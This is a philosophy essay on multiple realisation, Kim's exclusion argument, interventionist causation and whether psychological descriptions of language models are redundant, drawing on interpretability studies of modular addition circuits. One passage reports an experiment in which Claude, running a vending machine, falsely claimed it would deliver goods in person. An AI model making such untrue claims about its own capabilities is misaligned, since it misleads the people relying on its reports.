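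Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, found Kim's criticism persuasive but argued that much of the anti-reductionist position survives it. Defending his position against Kim, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics, meaning why physically unlike things should obey the same higher-level laws. Loewer (2009) later used Fodor's question as a title.

Kim's objection has a fairly good answer for some kinds. Natural selection, training or a designer can push very different materials towards the same behaviour, whereas nothing shaped jadeite and nephrite to do the same job. Someone who has only seen quartz watches can safely predict that the hour hand of a clockwork watch goes round every twelve hours, because watchmakers build both kinds to tell the time, but she can't safely predict what a strong magnet will do to it. If psychological kinds are like this, generalisations about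 them should carry over from one kind of system to another for the abilities that selection or training favoured, and much less reliably for side effects and breakdowns. Kim would then be right about a good part of psychology, but not all of it.

### How common is it?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) questions whether multiple realisation is widespread, which everyone in this debate so far has assumed. They argued that philosophers had used a coarser standard to compare minds than to compare brains. A philosopher who says that a hungry octopus and a hungry human are in the same psychological state ignores large differences in how they look for food and what they eat, but then counts small differences between their brains as enough to put them in different brain states. If the same standard is used for both comparisons, much of the mismatch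 between psychological states and brain states disappears. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists use what a brain area does to help identify it, and that they learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which would make little sense if every species had its own way of seeing.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro took the point further in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), arguing that a physical difference counts only if it is a different way of doing the job. A steel mousetrap and a brass one both catch mice with a spring, so they don't realise "mousetrap" in different ways, but a glue trap does. By this standard, swapping a neuron for a chip that sends the same signals would not show that a psychological state can be realised in different ways. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a blog post that raises similar doubts about the evidence, quotes Fodor in 1997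 as still "strongly inclined" to think that multiple realisation refutes reductionism "once and for all". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* suggests that the answer varies by case, and that memory is probably multiply realisable but water is not.

Fodor's side can answer that monkeys and humans inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor, so their similarity is weak evidence about systems that acquire the same ability separately. The mousetraps also suggest a limit to what Polger and Shapiro's standard can achieve, because "a spring that drives a bar" is already an abstract description that fits steel, brass and plastic. If human and octopus pain had the same mechanism at that level of abstraction, pain might reduce to a mechanism without reducing to physics.

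### Two ways to add on a clock face

Artificial neural networks provide a cleaner test, since researchers can train many of them separately on one task and then examine how each one does it. The most studied example is modular addition, addition that wraps round, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. This is an arithmetical ability, not a psychological state, but researchers can use it to test whether the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms.

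In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers, wrapping round to 0 at 59. The networks usually represented the numbers as points on a circle, but the researchers concluded that the networks used those points in different ways.

The *clock* method adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network that stores points as coordinates has to multiply coordinates to add angles, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

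The *pizza* method takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On the clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. This method needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and simple networks compute absolute values more easily.

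The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This gives the two methods different signatures. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for a possible answer c to the sum a + b are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

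When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The extra factor in the pizza formula falls to zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. The network compensated by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

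The clock and pizza circuits looked like the spring trap and the glue trap. Two later papers, which share several authors, dispute that reading in different ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles a classical theorem about remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks' looser version, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single one out. McCracken and colleagues compare the two circuits to programs that run the same search using different data structures. Fodor could welcome this result, since the networks would then have something in common that only a higher-level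 description captures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the circuits differ much. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined groups of neurons together instead of one by one. Both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in the same flat disc, the pizza pattern. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If so, the standard example of multiple realisation in neural networks was largely one mechanism with two descriptions, as Polger and Shapiro might have suspected.

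One of their designs, which received the two numbers side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead. The disc is a flattened torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as one family. Someone else could reasonably count them as two realisations, which would again raise Bechtel and Mundale's worry about coarse and fine comparisons. The circle itself is undisputed. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which it appeared, even though a general theory of how networks arrange their categories predicts many more than two dimensions.

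### Several circuits for one behaviour

A single network can also have several mechanistic explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One task was "exclusive or", in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a given circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found that each perfectly matched the network's internal states in more than one place.

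A single, fully known network can support several incompatible accounts of what it computes, which is a different problem from multiple realisation. This weakens the case for replacing psychological descriptions on the grounds that they are vague and mechanistic ones are definite. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for explanations that predict and control behaviour, even if those explanations are not unique. That would be enough to replace psychological descriptions in practice, but reducing a psychological state to a mechanism requires knowing which mechanism it is.

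Language models show something similar, although two papers from 2026 disagree about how serious it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models for one task, copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained other networks to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference. This evidence suggests that a published circuit diagram is one of many that would work, and that the stable finding is the more abstract one about copying. That supports a higher-level description, but one that is still mechanistic.

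*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices researchers make in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. If that holds up, defensible analyses can produce conflicting explanations. This need not contradict the results from changing the tokens, since changing the method of analysis is a different test.

In a further experiment, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested factual answers, which are closer to what people would call knowledge. Each question had an intermediate step. For example, the answer to one was Scar, but reaching it required first identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. Across three small models, this made the model prefer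 the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could produce the switch. So even within one model, there may be no single set of neurons whose state determines whether the model prefers "Scar" or "Simba". But activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect is disruption, and the result doesn't yet show that each set of neurons stores the fact about Simba.

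There is also evidence that separately trained language models arrive at similar mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite studies that found consistent circuits for one grammatical task across models of different sizes, and components in several model families that produce the next item in a sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday. These findings count against the idea that each new system will do everything in its own way. They also make Kim's local reductions look more feasible, because one mechanistic account could cover many models. But the models all share a general network design, the transformer, and learned from broadly similar text, so the findings may not extend to systems that differ as much as a human and an octopus.

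## If the mechanism causes everything, what is left for psychology to explain?

Putnam and Fodor used multiple realisation to defend psychology against reduction. Kim thought their defence had the unwelcome consequence that psychological states never cause anything. Suppose a woman wants more light and flips a switch. Certain neurons fire, the muscles in her arm contract and her finger moves. If the firing was enough to move her finger, her wanting more light seems to have played no part in causing the movement.

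The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* calls this the exclusion problem. Kim's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Psychological states are distinct from the physical states that realise them. Wanting more light is not the same thing as one pattern of firing, because a different pattern could realise the same desire.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the completeness, or causal closure, of the physical world.
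3. No event has more than one sufficient cause unless it is *overdetermined*, as when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him.
4. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined in this way.
5. So the woman's desire does not cause her finger to move.

Few people can accept this conclusion. Fodor wrote that if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". Kim didn't want to accept it either. He used the argument to show that the first premise must be rejected, and that a human desire is the neural state that realises it in humans. The desire and the neural state are then one cause, so the problem disappears. This means that human pain and octopus pain are not a single kind of thing, which Kim was already willing to accept.

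The third and fourth premises are weaker than they look. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim repeatedly relied on overdetermination without defining it precisely. The assassins example makes overdetermination seem like an unlikely coincidence because the assassins act independently. A desire and the firing that realises it aren't independent, so it is no coincidence that they always occur together.

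The argument also applies to anything else that different physical systems can realise, including hearts, storms and money. Some philosophers conclude that it must be wrong, since hearts obviously do pump blood. Others reply that we can't just assume that biological properties have effects of their own, and that someone still has to explain how they could. The heart example does make the argument suspect, but it doesn't show which premise is false.

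A natural reply is that the woman's desire is a cause because it made a difference. If she had not wanted more light, she would not have flipped the switch. Kim answered that this is true only because her desire depends on her neurons, so the desire may contribute nothing of its own. One way to test this is to imagine removing the desire while leaving her neurons exactly as they were. Her finger would still move, so the desire seems irrelevant. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer pointed out that the same test would make her neurons irrelevant too, because she would still have flipped the switch if she had wanted more light but her neurons had realised that desire differently.

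### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a psychological state can be a better candidate for the cause of behaviour than the physical state that realises it. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, so by Kim's reasoning the target's redness added nothing causally. But being scarlet is one way of being red, so one property can be causally relevant without excluding the other.

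Yablo's view was that red is *proportional* to the pecking. It includes everything that mattered and nothing that didn't. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, gives Yablo's definition, which has two conditions. A cause C is proportional to an effect E if:

- E would not have happened if any more general property had been present without C;
- E would still have happened if C had been present without any particular more specific version of it.

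"Red" meets both conditions. If the target had been some colour other than red, Sophie would not have pecked, and if it had been red but not scarlet, she still would have. "Scarlet" fails the first condition, because she would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Coloured" fails the second, because she would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red.

Yablo thought that a psychological state relates to its neural realisers much as red relates to its shades. If the woman's desire had involved a slightly different pattern of firing, she would still have flipped the switch, so her desire, rather than the exact pattern, is proportional to the flipping. The exact pattern may be proportional to something else, such as the precise path of her finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about hailing a cab. A belief explains why someone hails a cab at all,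 and the neural details explain the particular way her arm goes up.

The analogy with colour is imperfect. Two shades of red differ in colour, but the brains of a human and an octopus in pain differ in wiring and chemistry, which aren't differences between pains. Yablo's basic point doesn't depend on the analogy, though, because it requires only that a state can be sufficient for an effect without making a more general state causally irrelevant.

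He also held that the target's being scarlet did not cause Sophie to peck, which is harder to defend. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a quantity Y that depends on another quantity X, where X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6. On a strict reading of proportionality, X = 3 is too specific to be the cause of Y = 6, since X = 22 would also have produced it. But it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 on an occasion when X was 3.

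James Woodward, a philosopher of science, therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. His blog post *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two faults in causal claims. One is claiming a dependence that doesn't exist, as in "Sophie pecks at any coloured target". The other is leaving out a dependence that does exist. He considers "The scarlet colour caused her to peck" true, but it has the second fault because it leaves out crimson and the other shades of red that would also have made her peck.

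This is a sensible repair, but it weakens the case for higher-level explanations. A table could list every shade in the spectrum with "peck" or "no peck" beside each. Woodward accepts that such a table represents what Sophie's pecking depends on as fully as "red" does, though less concisely. Proportionality therefore permits the general description without requiring it. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, the more specific description would have been better.

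### Interventions, and when the details stop mattering

On Woodward's account of causation, called interventionism, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside without affecting Y except through X. Setting a value is different from observing it. For example, smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, so P(cancer | yellow fingers), the probability of cancer in someone with yellow fingers, is above average. But P(cancer | do(yellow fingers)) is no higher than average, because dyeing people's fingers yellow doesn't give them cancer.

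Desires pass this test. If someone tells the woman that a baby is asleep in the room, she stops wanting more light and leaves the switch alone. Interventionists can also reject the test for freeloading, because it requires changing the desire without changing the brain at all. Desires supervene on brains, so no such intervention is possible. Both the desire and the firing count as causes, because changing either can change what she does.

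That still doesn't show when we can ignore the firing. For this Woodward uses a condition he calls *conditional irrelevance*. His *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance* presents it as the condition under which a few higher-level variables can legitimately replace a great many lower-level ones. In symbols, the lower-level detail L is irrelevant to an effect E, given the higher-level state M, when

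P(E | do(M = m), do(L = l)) = P(E | do(M = m)) for every l that realises m.

The right side is the probability of E when we put the system into the higher-level state m without specifying the lower-level arrangement. The left side is the probability of E when we put it into m and also choose the exact arrangement, l. If the two probabilities are equal for every arrangement that realises m, the choice of arrangement makes no difference to E. Woodward adds that L must matter to E when M is free to vary, since otherwise L would have no effect on E for M to account for.

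A gas in a sealed box meets the condition, or very nearly does. Let M be the temperature, L the position and velocity of every molecule, and E a certain pressure on the walls. An enormous number of arrangements realise a temperature of 300 kelvin, and almost all of them produce the same pressure. The rare exceptions include an arrangement in which every molecule flies parallel to two of the walls and never hits them. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward requires only that almost all the realisers have the same effect.

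It fails for total cholesterol, for example. Two patients can have the same total but very different amounts of LDL, the kind that builds up in arteries, and so have different risks of heart disease. The instruction "Lower your total cholesterol to this figure" is ambiguous because its effect depends on how the patient carries it out. It fails for Sober's imaginary cigarettes for the same reason.

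Whether we need to know about a system's hardware to predict its behaviour can depend on how the system is set up. If a chess program always searches six moves ahead, we can predict its move from the program and the position, without knowing what chips it runs on. If it searches for ten seconds instead, it will look further ahead on a faster chip and may choose a different move, so we also need to know something about the hardware.

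The condition requires more than multiple realisation, because all the arrangements that realise the state, or nearly all, must have the same effect. Whether it is met depends on which effect we want to explain. In a 2023 workshop draft, *BATTER (MAN)ING FUNDAMENTALISM*, Woodward gives the example of the equations for fluid flow, which need almost nothing from molecular physics except a few constants such as viscosity. The classical theory of thin gases also explains a good deal, but it predicts the wrong specific heats (the energy needed to warm a substance by one degree), and physicists needed quantum mechanics to correct them. He concludes that autonomy comes in degrees. The autonomy of psychology is probably a matter of degree too. We can predict that the woman will flip the switch without knowing anything about her neurons, but we can't predict what an anaesthetic would do to her without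 that knowledge.

Woodward also separates autonomy from irreducibility, two ideas that Fodor had conflated. If every psychological variable exactly matched a neural one, psychology would reduce perfectly to neuroscience. Yet psychologists would need no information from neuroscientists, because their own variables would already contain it. So a successful reduction would not by itself make psychological explanations dispensable.

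L. R. Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake argue that Woodward's own standards favour physics. Woodward judges an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different, and a complete physics would answer all of them. He replies that an explanation has to display the answers, and that it isn't enough for them to follow in principle from a theory. Superconductivity, which Anderson also used as an example, illustrates his point. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand it, although he had helped to create the theory that describes the electrons involved. Woodward's reply is good for now, but it makes the advantage of higher-level explanations depend partly on what people have managed to work out. That advantage would shrink if someone produced a mechanistic explanation that displayed the same pattern.

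Christian List and Peter Menzies go further than Woodward. They argue that when an effect doesn't depend on how the higher-level state is realised, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which reverses Kim's argument. Woodward thinks neither needs to exclude the other. His view seems better, since it is odd to deny that the firing of the woman's neurons caused her finger to move.

Functionalists, who define psychological states by their causes and effects, still face a different problem. If pain is by definition whatever makes people wince, then "pain made him wince" is true but empty, like "the cause of the fire caused the fire". We can make the remark about the fire informative by describing the cause differently, for instance as a lit match, but a strict functionalist has no other description of pain. The problem is somewhat less serious for beliefs and desires, because none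 of them has a fixed effect. For example, someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

### Can a higher level contain more causal information?

If the details are irrelevant to an effect, the higher-level description explains it as well as the detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that the higher-level description can be better, using a measure called *effective information*. To calculate it, a researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is how much knowing the first state reduces uncertainty about the next. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

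In one system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability (⅓), and state 4 always leads to itself. The effective information is the total uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know which starting state we chose.

- We choose each state with probability ¼. The next state is 1 with probability 3 × ¼ × ⅓ = ¼, and the same goes for 2 and 3. It is 4 with probability ¼. Four equally likely outcomes make log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.
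- If we chose 1, 2 or 3, there are still three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If we chose 4, there is no uncertainty. The average is ¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits.
- The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we choose each with probability ½, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about what comes next, and knowing our choice removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The coarse description appears to contain more causal information than the detailed one, and Hoel calls this causal emergence.

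But the interventions have changed along with the description. Choosing A and B equally often puts the system into state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If we do the same at the detailed level, choosing state 4 with probability ½ and each of the others with probability ⅙, the total uncertainty is 3 × ⅙ × log₂ 6 + ½ × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.79 bits, the remaining uncertainty is ½ × 1.585 ≈ 0.79 bits, and the difference is 1 bit. Likewise, if we choose A three-quarters of the time and B one quarter, the coarse description gives 0.81 bits. The whole gain therefore comes from the choice of interventions, not from grouping the states.

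Hoel replies that choosing a level resembles choosing a good code for a noisy telephone line. The coarse description does usefully identify the interventions that work reliably. But anyone with the detailed description could carry out the same interventions, so the example doesn't show that the higher level has causal powers that the lower one lacks. The example does satisfy Woodward's condition, because starting from one of the three states in A rather than another makes no difference to whether the system will be in A or B next.

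### Is a language model "just" multiplying matrices?

A language model computes its next token mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. People often conclude from this that describing what it believes or wants is redundant. In 2023 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described such a model as "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has compared these systems to autocomplete. The philosopher Henry Shevlin discusses such claims in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) under the name "justaism", which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

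*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that the argument needs two more premises. The first is that the mechanistic and psychological explanations compete, so anyone who accepts one must reject the other. The second is that the mechanistic explanation is better. Shevlin is one of the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.

The first premise is hard to defend. Neurons can explain a person's behaviour, and most people don't think this rules out explaining it by beliefs. Shevlin uses Marr's levels to make the same point about language models. Matrix multiplication describes a model's algorithm and next-token prediction describes its task, but we can't tell from either whether a psychological description also applies. A debunker could use Kim's exclusion argument to claim that the explanations do compete, but that argument works equally well against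 human beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the debunker must either give up human beliefs too or explain why language models are different.

Another weakness of the argument "It was only trained to predict the next token" is that predicting the next token covers a great many tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly means doing a sum, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means completing an inference. We can't tell from the training objective whether a model learned to reason or memorised enough examples to predict well.

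Debunkers usually defend the second premise by appealing to simplicity, arguing that if matrix multiplication already accounts for the output, there is no need to add beliefs. But simplicity should decide between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also do well on other stories about mistaken beliefs. The fact that the model multiplies matrices doesn't alone support this prediction, since it would still be true if the model failed on all those stories.

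The claim that a model only multiplies matrices doesn't predict its answers, but a researcher who has the model's weights can run it on any story and find out exactly what it will answer. However, she gets one answer at a time, and the weights don't show her what the stories that the model gets right have in common. A psychological hypothesis could describe what they have in common, although it may be wrong.

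### What the debunker can still argue

The debunker can replace the slogan with a specific rival explanation, such as that the model passes the Sally-Anne test only because the wording resembles stories in its training data. This explanation does compete with the claim that the model keeps track of beliefs, and the two make different predictions about a story with an unfamiliar twist. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave that answer to altered versions which stated that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from this, because people make similar mistakes. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark.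 Their warning is fair for a single mistake, but a pattern of such failures would be good evidence for the rival explanation.

A model's reports about itself are easier to explain without psychology. People write constantly about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing would call itself happy or sad whether or not it was in any such state. Shevlin thinks this kind of redundancy is a greater threat to psychological explanation than the appeal to matrices, because it concerns how the model came to produce the words. He argues that humans learn to use them differently, through living in the world with other people. He also describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine, and Claude claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The argument from training is a strong reason not to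 take such reports at face value, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept a version of it for reports of conscious experience. It is much weaker against beliefs that we attribute to a model because of what it does.

Whether some psychological terms apply also depends on the mechanism. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many of them do well on tasks that others solve by picturing an object and rotating it. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls concepts that depend on the mechanism "deep" and includes nausea and pain among them, while "shallow" concepts depend mainly on patterns of behaviour. Belief is shallow according to Dennett, but Fodor thought that it requires internal representations structured like sentences. A debunker who sides with Fodor can argue that language models have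 no beliefs because they lack this structure. That would be a real argument, but it requires evidence about what the matrices compute, since matrices could in principle implement such a structure.

The debunker can also argue from Woodward's condition. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but sends a user who wants to see the national parliament to Sydney. To predict what it will do next, we would need to know which internal state produced the first answer and what else that state affects. "It believes Canberra is the capital" would then leave out details that matter, much as a total cholesterol figure does. Researchers can look for such failures by changing a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as a simpler causal model predicts, which is the idea behind a method called causal abstraction.

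## Are psychological explanations unfinished or mistaken mechanistic ones?

Someone who accepts that beliefs cause behaviour may still think that explanations citing them are provisional. Some philosophers regard a psychological explanation as an unfinished description of a mechanism, which neuroscientists will eventually complete, while others regard it as a mistaken one, which neuroscientists will eventually discard. We should expect something close to reduction if the first group is right, and elimination if the second is.

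### Sketches of mechanisms

Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it into simpler ones. A child can do long division, for example, because she can copy, multiply and subtract numbers, and does these things in the right order. Philosophers call this functional analysis. Many thought it was independent of neuroscience, since it doesn't specify which parts of the brain carry out the steps.

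Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that leaving out structure makes a functional analysis a *sketch* of a mechanism. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the argument, Piccinini wrote that filling in the missing structure turns the analysis into a full mechanistic explanation. On this view, a box labelled "multiply" is a placeholder for whatever does the multiplying.

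David Kaplan and Craver defended a related requirement the same year, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They held that a model explains something only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Its variables must represent parts, activities or features of their organisation, and the mathematical relations between variables must represent causal relations.

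One of their test cases is a model of finger movements. If people wag their two index fingers alternately and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in step. The model describes this with one equation,

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, and a and b are positive numbers. The fingers alternate when φ = 180°. A small deviation δ from 180° changes at the rate (a − 4b)δ, so it dies away only if b is greater than a/4. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and once it drops below ¼ the alternating pattern collapses. The equation predicts the switch well, but Kaplan and Craver think it only describes the behaviour, because φ, a and b don't stand for any parts of the nervous system.

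Saul Sternberg's memory experiment is harder for them to dismiss. Participants saw a short list of numbers, then a test number, and had to say whether it had been on the list. If people went through the list in their heads and stopped at a match, then with n numbers they would make (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the test number was there, and n when it wasn't. For a list of six that is 3.5 against 6, so "yes" answers should have been faster. They weren't, and Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before answering. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) reports Lawrence Shapiro's point that checking the whole list explains why "yes" answers are no faster, without mentioning any part of the brain.

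Sternberg's explanation may be false, however. James Townsend later showed that a search which compares the test number with every item at once can produce the same response times if it slows down as the list grows. Evidence about the brain might help decide between the two explanations, so psychologists have good reason to look for mechanisms. But Townsend's result only gives them reason to doubt that Sternberg's explanation is true, and doesn't show that it would be incomplete if it were true.

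Daniel Weiskopf made the general case against the mapping requirement in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011). Craver had argued that unless an explanation refers to real parts, we can't tell whether it describes how something does work or only how it might. Weiskopf replied that we can tell by looking for independent evidence of the simpler abilities it proposes. If we think the child divides by multiplying, we can test whether she can multiply. We can also ask whether an analysis is detailed enough, for instance whether people rotate a mental image two degrees at a time or five.

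One of Weiskopf's examples is JIM, a computer model of how people recognise objects. Its first layer represents the edges in a line drawing. Later layers find corners and axes of symmetry, combine them into simple solids such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and record how these are arranged. The last layer classifies the object. JIM also relies on links that transmit signals instantaneously, which no neuron could do, but Weiskopf thinks the model can still explain recognition. This is less convincing, because the links let JIM keep track of which features belong to the same solid, and the model explains how people do this only if something in the brain does the same job.

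Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued instead, in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), that leaving out details of the parts is normal mechanistic practice. In a pattern found in many cells, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z comes on only when both X and Y are active. If the signal that activates X is brief, X switches off before enough of Y's product has built up, and Z never comes on. This explains why the cell ignores brief signals, whatever molecules are involved. It is still an explanation by parts and their organisation, and adding the molecules' chemical structures would not improve it.

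*Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), by Mazviita Chirimuuta, extends this argument with an example from computational neuroscience. Neurons in many brain areas respond roughly as if each divided its input by the total activity of its neighbours, although the biological mechanism differs between areas. The division keeps responses within a usable range in both dim and bright light. This benefit explains why brains perform the division, and the explanation doesn't depend on the mechanism in any particular area.

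If mechanists accept explanations as abstract as these, much of the dispute is about the word "mechanistic". Rumana has a sensible proposal for the rest. She thinks the sketch argument succeeds when we want a full explanation of one particular action, because everything that made a difference to it is then relevant, including the parts. She thinks it fails when we want to explain a general type of behaviour, or why one thing happened rather than another, as Sternberg did. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* adds that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses are by giving reasons about what they ought to be. Their argument works better as advice to check whether the boxes in a diagram correspond to anything. Even a completed sketch would keep psychological terms, because the part that does the multiplying would still need its label.

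### Churchland's case for elimination

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a theory, which he called folk psychology, and that the theory is probably false. Its laws are so familiar that people don't notice them. According to one, if someone wants p, believes that doing q would bring about p, and is able to do q, then she will do q unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting p. Churchland pointed out that this has the same form as a law of physics, such as the law that a body of mass m under a force f accelerates at f/m, except that it uses propositions instead of numbers.

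Paul Churchland admitted that people predict one another remarkably well using folk psychology, but he argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning, or how someone runs to catch a ball. He thought it had barely improved since Sophocles. Its scope had also shrunk, since people once explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. His most serious objection was that its categories don't connect with those of neuroscience, whereas neuroscience fits with chemistry and evolutionary biology.

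Churchland also tried to answer the defence based on multiple realisation, using an example from alchemy. Alchemists thought that metals were shiny because a spirit called mercury was in them. A clever alchemist could have replied to the new chemistry that "ensouled by mercury" describes a functional state, which anything is in if it shines, melts when heated and so on, and that many substances can realise this state. The reply would have protected a terrible theory. Churchland was at least right that showing a state could have many physical forms doesn't show that anything is in it.

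Churchland's evidence that folk psychology is false is weaker. Beliefs and desires are mainly supposed to explain what people do and say, so it's hardly a fault that they don't explain sleep. Scientific psychologists have also added a good deal to folk psychology since Sophocles. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people generally dislike losing a sum of money more than they like gaining it, and used this to predict which gambles people would refuse. Aaron Beck treated depression by helping patients examine their beliefs about themselves. All three built on ordinary ideas about what people want and believe, and Beck applied them to mental illness, which is on Churchland's list of failures.

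Other critics deny that folk psychology is a scientific theory. Radu Bogdan describes it as a practice that people evolved for sharing information about one another, with no commitment to how the mind works internally. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that the term is ambiguous in a way that affects whether Churchland's argument works. Calling folk psychology a practice doesn't fully protect it from criticism, because people still use it to make predictions, and the predictions can fail.

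### Phlogiston, temperature and genes

Churchland could answer that false theories sometimes predict well, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did. But astronomers who rejected Ptolemy's theory went on believing in planets. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use this example to show that, besides offering a better theory, eliminativists must establish that nothing in it is close enough to a belief to deserve the name. Ramsey and his co-authors admit that no general rule settles this and that it is a matter of judgement.

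Chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance they had thought escaped from things as they burned. Metals get heavier when they burn, which Antoine Lavoisier explained by saying that they combine with oxygen. Nothing in his chemistry did what phlogiston was meant to do. Physicists also dropped caloric, an invisible fluid they had thought carried heat, but they kept temperature and identified it, for a gas, with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Biologists kept the concept of the gene too, although, as Kitcher argued, no molecular definition covers every gene. They revised the concept, though. Many early geneticists had pictured genes as indivisible beads on a string, but in the 1950s Seymour Benzer showed that chromosomes can exchange material in the middle of a gene.

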